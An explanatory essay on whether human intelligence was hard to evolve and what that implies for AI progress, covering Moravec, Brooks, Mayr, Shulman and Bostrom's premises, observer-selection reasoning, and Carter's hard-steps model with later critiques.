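# Was human intelligence easy or hard to evolve, and what does the answer say about AI progress?

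## The argument from evolution and the objection from rarity

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) uses the history of life to estimate how hard it is to build a machine as capable as a person. Natural selection works without foresight, yet it turned an ape into a human in six or seven million years, a short time by evolutionary standards. Supporters infer that the final stage in reaching human intelligence cannot be very difficult, so machines that match animals should soon match people. Critics reply that animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years, in many millions of species, and only one of those species has developed science. They conclude that human intelligence is probably hard to reach, however quickly its final stage evolved.

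Biologists had this debate in the 1960s about whether intelligent beings live on other planets. AI researchers took it up in the 1970s, and it still shapes their expectations of how soon machines will match humans.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "intelligence", so this section defines three terms. Human-level intelligence is the ability to build up science and technology, which only humans have among living species. The animal steps are the changes that led from the first nervous systems to brains like those of apes, crows or octopuses. The human step is the change from the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to *Homo sapiens*.

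### Sutton and Karpathy

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked what lets humans go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He disagreed with the focus on what sets humans apart, and was more interested in how humans and other animals both learn by trying things out and predicting what will happen next. If researchers understood a squirrel, he said, they would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and language was only a small veneer on top. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that Arctic hunters must copy their elders because nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal. Sutton accepted this account but still called such copying a small addition to basic learning.

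Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving programme, gave a more divided answer a month later in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*. His intuition was that intelligence should be "a fairly rare event". He imagined a thousand planets like Earth and mentioned the biochemist Nick Lane, who expects something like bacteria on most of them. Then he tried to estimate difficulty from how long each stage had lasted. Bacteria existed for two billion years before complex cells appeared, so that change was probably hard. Animals have existed for perhaps a tenth of Earth's lifespan, and on that timescale intelligence is maybe "not too tricky". He was still surprised that any animal had come to create and accumulate knowledge, because he would have expected evolution to get stuck on bigger muscles.

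Sutton and Karpathy disagree less than they seem to. Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he takes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, and a squirrel has a good deal of that. Karpathy's surprise is about accumulated knowledge, which a squirrel lacks entirely. Both could be right, because a squirrel's brain might contain nearly all the machinery of a human mind, while the small remaining change might still occur on very few planets. Sutton's remark concerns only the size of that change, not how likely it is.

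### A timeline

The dates below are rounded, and the older ones are uncertain by tens of millions of years or more. The dates for the common ancestors humans share with octopuses, crows and elephants come from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), which examines the evolutionary argument premise by premise.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.54 billion | Earth forms |
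| At least 3.5 billion | Single-celled life |
| About 1.7 billion or earlier | Cells with nuclei, the kind from which animals later arose |
| Roughly 600 million | First animals with nervous systems |
| At least 560 million | Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature |
| About 540 million | The Cambrian explosion begins: most major animal groups enter the fossil record |
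| About 300 million | Last common ancestor of humans and crows |
| Over 200 million | First mammals |
| About 100 million | Last common ancestor of humans and elephants |
| About 60 million | Early primates |
| About 36 million | Oldest known squirrels |
| 6 to 7 million | The human line splits from that of chimpanzees |
| About 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* |
| About 12,000 | Farming |
| About 5,000 | Writing |

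The human step therefore took about 1% of the time since the first nervous systems and about 0.2% of the time since life began.

These dates rule out a claim Patel made in the Karpathy interview. Building on Sutton's remark, he said that squirrel intelligence arrived right after the Cambrian explosion, as soon as there was enough oxygen, so the underlying algorithm may be quite simple. He allowed that the speed might have been an accident, and Karpathy replied that it was hard to tell. Cambrian animals were arthropods such as trilobites, various worms, and small swimming relatives of fish. Mammals came more than 300 million years later, and squirrels about 500 million years later, when roughly 94% of the time between the first nervous systems and the present had passed.

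A weaker version of the claim may still be true. Insects, molluscs and vertebrates can all learn from reward and punishment, and their lineages had separated by the early Cambrian. Either their common ancestor could learn this way or the ability evolved several times. If trial-and-error learning is the core of intelligence, as Sutton believes, some form of that core may well be very old. But this is evidence about how something like a worm learns. The early evolution of a simple learning algorithm does not explain why it took so long to get from worms to squirrels.

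### The argument from elapsed time

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, brought evolution into the debate about AI. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he pointed out that intelligent animals had evolved independently among the vertebrates and the molluscs, whose common ancestor had little more than a net of nerves. He counted birds as another case because their cleverness depends on brain regions that mammals lack. He compared AI to flight before the aeroplane, when birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible and inventors mostly lacked a powerful enough engine. He estimated that intelligent nervous systems were about a million times more powerful than computers, and he thought electronics could close the gap in a decade.

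The comparison with flight is weaker than it looks, because birds, bats and insects all fly, but Moravec's octopuses and crows do not do science. His examples cover only the steps to animal intelligence. He knew that no other species had produced a culture comparable to that of modern humans. He attributed the difference to culture itself, and suggested that humans were probably not the most individually intelligent animals on the planet.

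Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, came closer to the later argument. He observed that nearly all natural systems with the kinds of abilities AI researchers want are large animals that move about, and concluded that roving robots lie on the direct path to human equivalence. His 1988 book *Mind Children* made the argument from elapsed time. It described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as holding a billion years of experience of the world, and abstract thought as a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called reasoning a veneer, as Sutton did 37 years later. He argued that selection has had very little time to improve abstract thought, so people are not especially good at it and a machine has less to match. He used this to explain what is now known as Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find some reasoning tasks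 easier than seeing and walking.

Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution. At that ratio, 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to 50 years of engineering, provided that capacity is what machines lack.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave the plainest version of the argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990). He traced the history of life from single cells 3.5 billion years ago to writing less than 5,000 years ago, and concluded that language, problem solving and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He considered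 this the hard part because it took most of that time to evolve. Some of his dates have since changed (he put the first primates at 120 million years ago and farming at 19,000), but it is still true that language and reason appeared late and took much less time.

It is less clear what the pattern implies. Most of Brooks's 3.5 billion years passed before any animal had a nerve cell, and much of the evolution in that period was of cell chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. Counting only from the first nervous systems removes that problem, and the human step still looks brief, so a more modest version of the argument holds.

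Brooks himself raised a more awkward objection: the same dates could suggest that symbols were the key invention, since everything went quickly once they appeared. AI researchers could then skip the long early period and work on symbols directly. Brooks rejected this reading because mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than robots like his own, which were built around direct links between sensing and acting. That was a fair observation about the robots of the time, but it is not evidence from evolution, and the timeline by itself fits either reading.

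A change can also be quick once it begins but unlikely to begin. If a burglar opens a safe in seconds because the first combination he tries at random is correct, his speed doesn't show that the safe was easy to open. Similarly, the figure of six or seven million years for the human step comes from the one lineage where it happened. Brooks's argument needs the further premise that other lineages in a similar position would probably have gone the same way, which the critics deny.

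### The objection from rarity

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson made the case in 1964 in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*, which argued against the hope of finding human-like beings on other planets. He argued that humans evolved through a very long chain of particular circumstances and that a difference early in the chain would have changed the outcome, so nobody should expect another planet to repeat it.

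In a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan about the search for radio signals from other civilizations, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that the kind of intelligence a civilization requires is unlikely to evolve. As many as fifty billion species may have arisen since life began, he said, and only one acquired it. Traits that selection readily favours, such as eyes, have evolved scores of times. Sagan replied that there could be many routes to high intelligence besides the human one. Even if each were improbable, the chance that some lineage takes one of them could still be considerable.

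Sagan's reply works well against Simpson, whose argument shows at most that humans in particular were unlikely. It is weaker against Mayr, because Earth's other lineages could have taken any of those routes and none has reached human-level intelligence. But Mayr's figure exaggerates the number of real attempts. Most of his billions of species were microbes, plants or small invertebrates that had no prospect of evolving a large brain within any short period, and closely related species are hardly independent trials. Far fewer lineages came within reach of human-level intelligence, and nobody knows how many. The first species to develop technology may also prevent others from following, so people would find only one such species even if the step were fairly easy.

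Brooks looked at how time was divided along the one lineage that led to humans, while Mayr looked at how many of all lineages evolved human-level intelligence. A step that is improbable in any one lineage but quick once it starts would produce both findings.

### The premises

The philosopher David Chalmers put the evolutionary argument in a short form in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical processes; if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long; so they probably will. Shulman and Bostrom break the middle claim into parts, and their version runs roughly as follows:

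1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before long.
5. Therefore engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

They regard the opening premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The dispute is over the two in between.

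"Hard" in premise 2 means improbable. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possible worlds. In one, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life evolve them. In the other, only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life does. In either world, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only those who exist can collect the evidence. We therefore cannot infer that intelligence was not hard to evolve directly from the fact that it evolved here.

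Premise 2 also covers two separate questions, whether the animal steps were hard and whether the human step was. Other animals provide the best evidence on the animal steps. If octopuses and crows reached complex learning and tool use independently of the human line, luck in that line cannot fully explain those abilities. Shulman's slides on the subject describe three possibilities that remain. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus, or that step may be hard. Or the common ancestor of all these animals may, by great luck, have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend, in which case the later successes all depend on that early luck.

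There is no second case to compare with the human step, so the evidence on it has to come from other sources. Comparisons of human and ape brains and genes can show how much changed. Fossils and tools can show whether the change was gradual, and how much of the human advantage comes from culture rather than the individual brain. The timing of major events in the history of life also limits how many improbable steps there could have been. On the model that Shulman and Bostrom use, at most one very improbable step is likely to have occurred since the split from chimpanzees. A long series of such steps is therefore unlikely, but a single one remains possible and would be enough to make the human step hard.

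Biology alone cannot settle whether the difficulty carries over to engineers, as premise 3 assumes. Supporters of the premise can point to several handicaps that natural selection worked under. Larger brains use more energy and slow down growth, so greater intelligence was often not an advantage, and much selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. An engineer can select for intelligence directly. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Anyone confident enough that programmers will find clever new methods does not need that argument, since such programmers could solve problems that natural selection could not.

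Doubts of this kind are as old as Moravec's essay. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file from the same month that carries John McCarthy's initials, rejected the idea that computing power was the main thing missing. According to the file, the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec thought necessary. The relevant evidence is the record of AI systems and the amount of computation evolution used, which matters most if engineers plan to imitate evolution directly.

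If the rarity objection succeeds, it defeats premise 2 and removes one reason to expect human-level AI soon. It does not show that such AI is far off, because a problem can be hard for natural selection but manageable for engineers who start somewhere else. Karpathy, for example, told Patel that the evolution of intelligence surprised him, but also that he expected the remaining problems of AI to take about a decade. He is wary of comparisons with animals because engineers train their systems on text that humans have already written, rather than rerunning evolution. They therefore begin with the products of the evolutionary step whose difficulty is in dispute.

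## What our own existence and the timing of evolution can show

Because of the observation selection effect, our existence alone seems unable to support premise 2 of the evolutionary argument, that human intelligence was not hard to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about whether the selection effect is as damaging as it looks. Some think that a person's own existence is strong evidence that observers are common, which would be enough to support premise 2. Anyone who rejects that view needs evidence that is unaffected by the selection effect, and the dates of the main events in the history of life provide some.

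### Two ways to reason from existence

Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if tails, a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people and know the set-up. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, meaning all the actual observers of your kind. Before you see your room number, heads and tails remain equally likely, because everyone in the experiment is in your position either way. After heads, everyone has a room between 1 and 10, but after tails only 1% of people do. A number in that range is therefore 100 times as likely after heads, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 100/101,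 or about 99%.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number then favours heads by the same factor, which brings you back to even odds.

Both rules give an uncomfortable answer at some point. With SSA, you end up 99% sure that a fair coin landed heads, although the first ten rooms would have had people in them either way. With SIA, the mere fact that you exist makes you 99% sure at the start that it landed tails.

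The choice matters a great deal for estimating how hard intelligence was to evolve. If you use SSA and count all evolved intelligent beings as observers of your kind, your existence is no evidence about the difficulty, because every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. Traits that observers could do without can still provide evidence. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the use of echoes to find objects. If you thought it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, then finding it on Earth should make you think the higher figure is 100 times as likely as the lower one. Under SSA, the useful evidence therefore comes from facts that the presence of observers does not guarantee, such as which abilities evolved outside the human line and how long each stage of evolution took.

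SIA strongly favors the easy hypothesis, almost regardless of the details. If human-level intelligence evolves on most living planets, there are about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many beings like us as there would be if it evolved on one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, so SIA raises the odds of the easy hypothesis by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that no realistic evidence could outweigh this. Even if biological evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

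SIA favours theories on which many observers see what we see, so it does not imply that intelligence is as easy as possible to evolve. We live on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no other civilizations. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, few civilizations would find themselves on such an old planet, and earlier ones might have settled the Earth before humans appeared. The economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilizations that spread across a galaxy. SIA favours a filter that comes after intelligence evolves, because the universe can then contain many civilizations like ours that each see an empty sky. This could happen if interstellar travel is impossible, for example, or if civilizations nearly always destroy themselves. After allowing for these complications, and for the possibility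 that we live in a computer simulation, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

Many people distrust this argument because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same reasoning leads to conclusions that few would accept elsewhere. If you assign any probability above zero to the existence of infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, borrow the example of a theory that every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes". Under SIA, this theory would be hard to refute, because its huge population would outweigh its implausibility. Some defenders of SIA accept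 such results. They also value the rule because it blocks the Doomsday Argument, which uses SSA to infer that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect.

So premise 2 is fairly safe for someone who accepts SIA. Everyone else has to work with the evolutionary record.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the Earth produced a scientific civilization rather late in its lifetime. Evolution took more than four billion years to get there, and on current estimates the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly another billion. The time evolution took is thus of the same order as the total time available.

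Carter found this odd. The average time evolution needs to produce a civilization depends on factors like mutation and natural selection, while the habitable period depends on how fast the Sun burns hydrogen. If the two are unrelated, one could be thousands or billions of times longer than the other, and it would be a strange coincidence for them to match.

He therefore considered the two cases in which they differ greatly. If civilization usually evolves in far less time than a planet stays habitable, ours should have appeared when the Earth was young. It didn't, so Carter rejected this case. If civilization usually takes far longer to evolve, most planets never produce one. On the few that do, it must appear before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and it will probably appear well into the available time, as ours did. Carter concluded that civilizations are rare and that ours was very lucky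 to appear at all.

Carter's argument depends on two assumptions. Before looking at the dates, he treated an enormous range of timescales for evolution as plausible, so a match with the Sun's lifetime would look like an unlikely coincidence. He also assumed that nothing else had held evolution back. Critics have challenged both assumptions, but they lead to a model with exact and rather surprising consequences.

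### Why all hard steps take about the same time

Carter pictured the path to civilization as a series of steps that must happen in order. Most are easy and happen soon after they become possible. A few are hard steps, which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. He assumed that each hard step has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous step is complete.

Call the habitable period T and the number of hard steps n. Let the chance per year of each step be λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on up to λ<sub>n</sub>. These chances are so small that, even over the whole period T, each step will probably not happen. The probability that the steps happen in n particular years, in the right order, is then very nearly the product

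λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × … × λ<sub>n</sub>.

The years themselves do not appear in this product. Every set of dates in the right order is therefore about equally likely. Adding up all the possible sets gives the probability that the planet completes every step in time:

λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × … × λ<sub>n</sub> × T<sup>n</sup> / n!

where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n and allows for the fixed order. The chance of success grows as T<sup>n</sup>, so with five hard steps a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to succeed.

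The difficulty of the hard steps affects how many planets succeed, but it has almost no effect on when a successful planet completes them. If there are n hard steps and the planet is habitable for a time T, the completion dates are distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of T/(n + 1), since nothing distinguishes one piece from another. The first n pieces are the waits for the hard steps, and the last is the time between the final hard step and the end of the habitable period.

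The same picture gives the chance of an unusually short wait. For the first piece to be longer than some time g, all n points must land beyond g. Each point does so with probability 1 − g/T, so the chance for all of them is (1 − g/T)<sup>n</sup>. The other pieces have the same distribution. The chance that a given wait is shorter than g is therefore

1 − (1 − g/T)<sup>n</sup>.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, illustrated the result with an example about locks. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and you hear only about attempts that succeed. In one successful attempt, the locks took about 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. The two easy locks took roughly their usual times. The other three took about as long as each other, although the last normally takes 100 times as long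 as the third. On average, in successful attempts, the third lock takes 12 minutes and the fourth and fifth take 14 minutes each, leaving another 14 minutes at the end.

Only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. If the last lock took a million years to open on average, successes would be far rarer, but in those successes it would still take about a quarter of an hour.

This is a problem for judging difficulty by duration, as Karpathy and Brooks both did. If the steps they had in mind were hard in Carter's sense, we could learn almost nothing from their durations about which was harder. For the same reason, Hanson denied that the early appearance of life on Earth shows that life starts easily.

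### How many hard steps there were

The dates suggest how many hard steps there were, though not how hard each one was. More hard steps divide the line into shorter pieces, so less habitable time should remain at the end. Carter first assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen in its core, another five billion years or so. That would leave about half of the habitable time remaining, so he estimated one or two hard steps.

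Later climate studies cut the estimate of how long the Earth will remain habitable to about a billion years. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. His best fit was five steps, or six if life began on Mars and later reached the Earth. His candidates are the origin of life, bacteria that release oxygen, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilization. The estimate is loose, because some research cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that as many as 12 steps would still fit the timing reasonably well, and the best fit falls to two or three if the Earth has 1.9 billion habitable years left, which is at the long end of recent estimates.

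The model gives a much clearer result when the number of hard steps is large. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, Hanson calculated that only 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as the Earth did. With 100 hard steps, a habitable period of 5.5 billion years and a billion years left, the figure is about two in a billion. Shulman and Bostrom count this in favour of the evolutionary argument. Luck could have got our ancestors past a few improbable steps, but if human intelligence had required hundreds of them, we should expect to find ourselves much closer to the end of the Earth's habitable period.

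### The last 600 million years

The same formula shows how surprising the speed of the later stages would be if they contained a hard step. With T = 5.5 billion years and n = 5, the average wait is about 920 million years. The table gives the chance of a wait no longer than the one observed, for different times at which the last hard step could have become possible. The right-hand column compares the hard step with the best-fitting easy step, whose expected time equals the observed time.

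| When the last step became possible | Chance that a hard step takes no longer | How much better the best-fitting easy step predicts this wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million years ago (split from chimpanzees) | 0.5% | 68 times |
| 60 million years ago (early primates) | 5% | 7 times |
| 500 million years ago (early nervous systems) | 38% | 1.2 times |
| 600 million years ago (the earliest date for nervous systems) | 44% | 1.1 times |

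If a step became possible only with the early primates, the speed with which it happened is evidence that it was easy. Hard steps seldom finish within 60 million years, even on the lucky planets where they finish at all, and the timing we observe is about seven times as likely if the step was easy as if it was hard. Someone who strongly believed the step was hard could still think so after seeing this evidence, but would have to be less confident.

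The timing of evolution is almost useless for judging whether a step that became possible with early nervous systems was hard. A wait of 500 million years is somewhat shorter than average for a hard step, but entirely ordinary. The fact that animals have existed for only a small part of the Earth's history is therefore little evidence that human intelligence evolved easily, since we would see much the same thing if a hard step separated the first animals from humans.

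Two hard steps are very unlikely to have happened in the last six million years, because the second would have had to follow the first within that time. The chance of such a short gap is about 0.5%, and even with 12 hard steps in total it is only 1.3%. This does not count against a single hard step in the same period. Only easy steps remain after the last hard one, so observers should appear soon afterwards. If the human step was the last hard step, a civilization should find it in its recent past.

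This depends on when the wait for the human step began. Perhaps any animal with a reasonably capable brain had a tiny chance of taking it, and the wait lasted hundreds of millions of years before an African ape did. In that case, the speed of the final change is no evidence that the step was easy. But perhaps only the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had what was required. Then the wait lasted just six or seven million years, and a hard step would be completed that quickly on only about one in 200 successful planets. Critics who call the human step hard therefore have a stronger case if they argue that many earlier animals could have taken it and did not. Mayr's version of the rarity objection already takes this form, since he counted all the species that failed to develop a civilization.

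Catastrophes could weaken these numbers, because Carter's model treats a completed step as permanent. An asteroid, for example, could wipe out the only animals that had taken it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the model to include such setbacks. On a successful planet, the next step has to happen before a catastrophe undoes the last one, so improbable steps can follow each other more quickly than Carter's formula suggests. For illustration, if disasters undid the evolution of primates once every 100 million years on average, the chance that a hard step following the first primates takes less than 60 million years would rise from 5% to about 47%. Nobody knows the true rate, but Shulman and Bostrom think realistic rates would only modestly weaken Carter's estimate of the number of steps.

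The yearly chance of a step could also change, for example because more animal lineages became capable of evolving intelligence. Carter thought that allowing for this would add little, since the scatter in the dates is about as large as the average gap. That is fair for the broad pattern, but a changing chance matters more when the argument depends on a single short wait.

The timeline of evolution also can't rule out some ways that intelligence could be hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first type to appear usually cannot develop into a human-level brain. It spreads into every available habitat and keeps better types from evolving. Only a few planets start with the right type, and there the later steps are easy. Intelligence would be very rare, but on the planets where it evolved, the timeline would look the same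 as if every step were easy.

### Rarity inferred from the dates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restated Carter's argument to show how much of the conclusion comes from the evidence and how much from the starting assumptions. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that some steps were hard and estimated how many, whereas they fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would normally take. Their models had two, three or four steps, chosen from the origin of life, the first cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

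They assumed almost nothing about the expected times, giving equal weight to each tenfold range from about five minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years. The lower limit is roughly as fast as bacteria can divide, and the upper limit is about two billion times as long as the Earth stays habitable. They then updated these expectations using the dates of the transitions, and corrected for the fact that we could observe the dates only if every transition finished in time.

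The dates count strongly against very short expected times, since a transition with an expected time of a million years would almost never take a billion. They do not count in the same way against very long expected times, because nobody is around to observe the planets where the transition failed. After correcting for this selection effect, a transition expected to take a trillion years is a good explanation for one that took a billion, though it would otherwise look like a poor one. Expected times of a trillion years and a trillion trillion years fit the evidence about equally well.

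The model with life, complex cells and intelligence assigns less than 1% of its final probability to expected times short enough to give an Earth-like planet even a 1% chance of producing intelligence. It assigns about 94% to times that make the chance smaller than one in 10<sup>12</sup>, and 70% to times that make it smaller than one in 10<sup>24</sup>. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars, so if the chance were that small, we would probably be alone in it.

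But the model's starting assumptions were already pessimistic. Before any dates were added, it gave a 73% probability that an Earth-like planet has less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence, and a 49% probability that the chance is below one in 10<sup>12</sup>. The evidence moved these figures a long way, mainly by removing the possibility that everything happens fast. It left a huge range of slow possibilities that had been in the model from the beginning.

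Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate what a more hopeful person would have to assume. The three-step model gives even odds that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence only if the expected time for each step is capped at about 16 billion years. They consider a cap that low excessively cautious, because some biological changes may require a very exact combination of rare events. Chance alone would practically never assemble a long chain of components in one particular arrangement. If human language needed a specific set of genetic changes, none of them useful until all were present, the expected time for it to evolve could be immense.

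But this is what the two sides dispute. If each small improvement in language helped its speakers to survive or have children, selection could have built it up gradually, as it built the eye, and there would be little reason to consider waits of 10<sup>19</sup> years. We cannot tell from the dates whether this happened. Evidence from genes, brains and fossils can make the very long times more or less plausible, and it should carry more weight than a prior that treats every tenfold range of times as equally likely.

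The result also doesn't show which part of evolution was hard. The last transition in the three-step model runs from the first complex cells, about 1.8 billion years ago, to the present. It includes the origin of animals, the evolution of brains and the step from apes to humans. The dates would fit just as well if complex animals were hard to evolve and everything after them was easy. Intelligence could also be rare because life itself almost never starts, which would not be an obstacle to engineers building AI. The paper is much better evidence that civilizations are rare in the universe than that getting from apes to humans was hard.

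The conclusion also depends on rejecting SIA. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues weight each possibility by its chance of producing intelligent life, as SIA requires, the model gives almost no weight to extremely slow rates and favours rates that reliably lead to intelligence.

### Habitable for bacteria, but not for people

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly because he found it hard to think of any reason for a long delay. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues, a team of earth scientists and astronomers, reply that Earth's past suggests several reasons. They argue that the planet was unfit for complex life during most of its history, and that each major kind of organism may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

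Their main example is oxygen. The early atmosphere contained practically none. Bacteria added it through photosynthesis, and by about 2.2 billion years ago it had become a permanent part of the air. It probably stayed at a small fraction of today's level for more than a billion years, and settled near the modern level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

Complex cells need perhaps 0.001% to 0.4% of the present amount of oxygen, and the simplest animals need around 0.1% to 1%. Mills and colleagues estimate that humans need at least 53% to 59%, based on the highest permanent settlements, where the air is thin. An open fire needs about 88%, so a civilization that smelts metal or burns fuel needs nearly modern air. On these figures, the Earth has been suitable for people for only about the last 9% of its history.

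This changes Carter's calculation. If the habitable period for humans began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, humans arrived less than a third of the way through it. That would not be late, so five hard steps would no longer be needed to explain the timing.

However, a single hard step is still quite possible. If there were one hard step in a period of 1.4 billion years, 29% of successful planets would complete it within the first 400 million years. Mills and colleagues offer a good reason why large, active animals appeared late, but the air had been breathable for nearly 400 million years before humans evolved. They also give reasons that don't depend on timing for doubting that the human step was improbable, such as the possibility that the first species to take it kept others from following.

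The authors say they have not refuted Carter's hard-steps model, and they agree that their five candidate steps fit it rather well. The candidates are life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. They are separated by 840 million years on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, which is the sort of loose regularity the model predicts.

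Carter had answered an earlier version of the oxygen argument in his 2007 paper. He pointed out that living things produced the oxygen, so if the process depended on a hard step, such as the evolution of the right bacteria or of sexual reproduction, the wait for oxygen was part of the wait for hard steps. He added that if the delay had a purely physical cause, the useful period would be roughly the last billion years and the next billion, and the best estimate would return to one or two hard steps.

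Mills and colleagues recognize the first difficulty, which is that their explanation works only if oxygen-producing bacteria were likely to evolve and the oxygen was then likely to build up. They cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once such bacteria existed. If the rise was instead a lucky event, planets like ours are still rare, but because of geology rather than biology.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested the effect of oxygen four years before the *Science Advances* paper. They changed their model so that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. This made fast evolution look considerably more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that give a planet less than one chance in 10<sup>12</sup> of producing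 intelligence. The result shows that a late start does not rule out extremely hard steps. But the 60% depends on the same wide range of starting assumptions, so anyone who finds waits of 10<sup>19</sup> years far-fetched has little reason to accept it.

They raise a better objection when they ask why the delays should be so long. If oxygen took four billion years to reach modern levels because the Earth's crust and chemistry changed slowly, the coincidence that puzzled Carter returns in another form, since there is no obvious reason why those changes should take about as long as the Sun takes to make the planet uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues suggest that other planets may gain oxygen much faster than the Earth did, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the Earth was fast, slow or typical.

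Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, criticises the hard-steps model on cosmological grounds. He assumes that many universes exist with different physical constants and that we should be fairly typical among all their observers. If so, he finds, the hard-steps model would make us very unlikely to be in this universe. He also thinks biology counts against the model. However, several models that explain our late arrival by the slow build-up of oxygen fail the same cosmological test, so it does little to favour Mills and colleagues over Carter, even for someone who believes in the other universes.

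### What would settle it

The clearest evidence against a hard step would be finding that it had happened twice independently. If astronomers found life on Mars that had arisen separately from life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be extremely improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars would share an ancestor with ours. They also predict that biologists will not find easy routes to the first living things or the first complex cells, so an experiment that revealed one would count against their view.

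Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even finding signs of complex cells from three billion years ago would not rule out an expected time of more than a trillion years for such cells to evolve, although this would move their appearance back by more than a billion years. To do so for the origin of life, the researchers would need evidence that it happened within about five million years of the Earth becoming habitable.

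Red dwarfs provide another test of the hard-steps model. These small, dim stars make up about three-quarters of ordinary stars, and a typical one lasts around a trillion years. Because the chance of completing n hard steps grows as T<sup>n</sup>, nearly all civilizations should live near red dwarfs if planets there are otherwise as suitable as the Earth, but ours does not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something, perhaps violent flares, makes those planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. If astronomers found that the planets were suitable after all, that would be strong evidence against the model.

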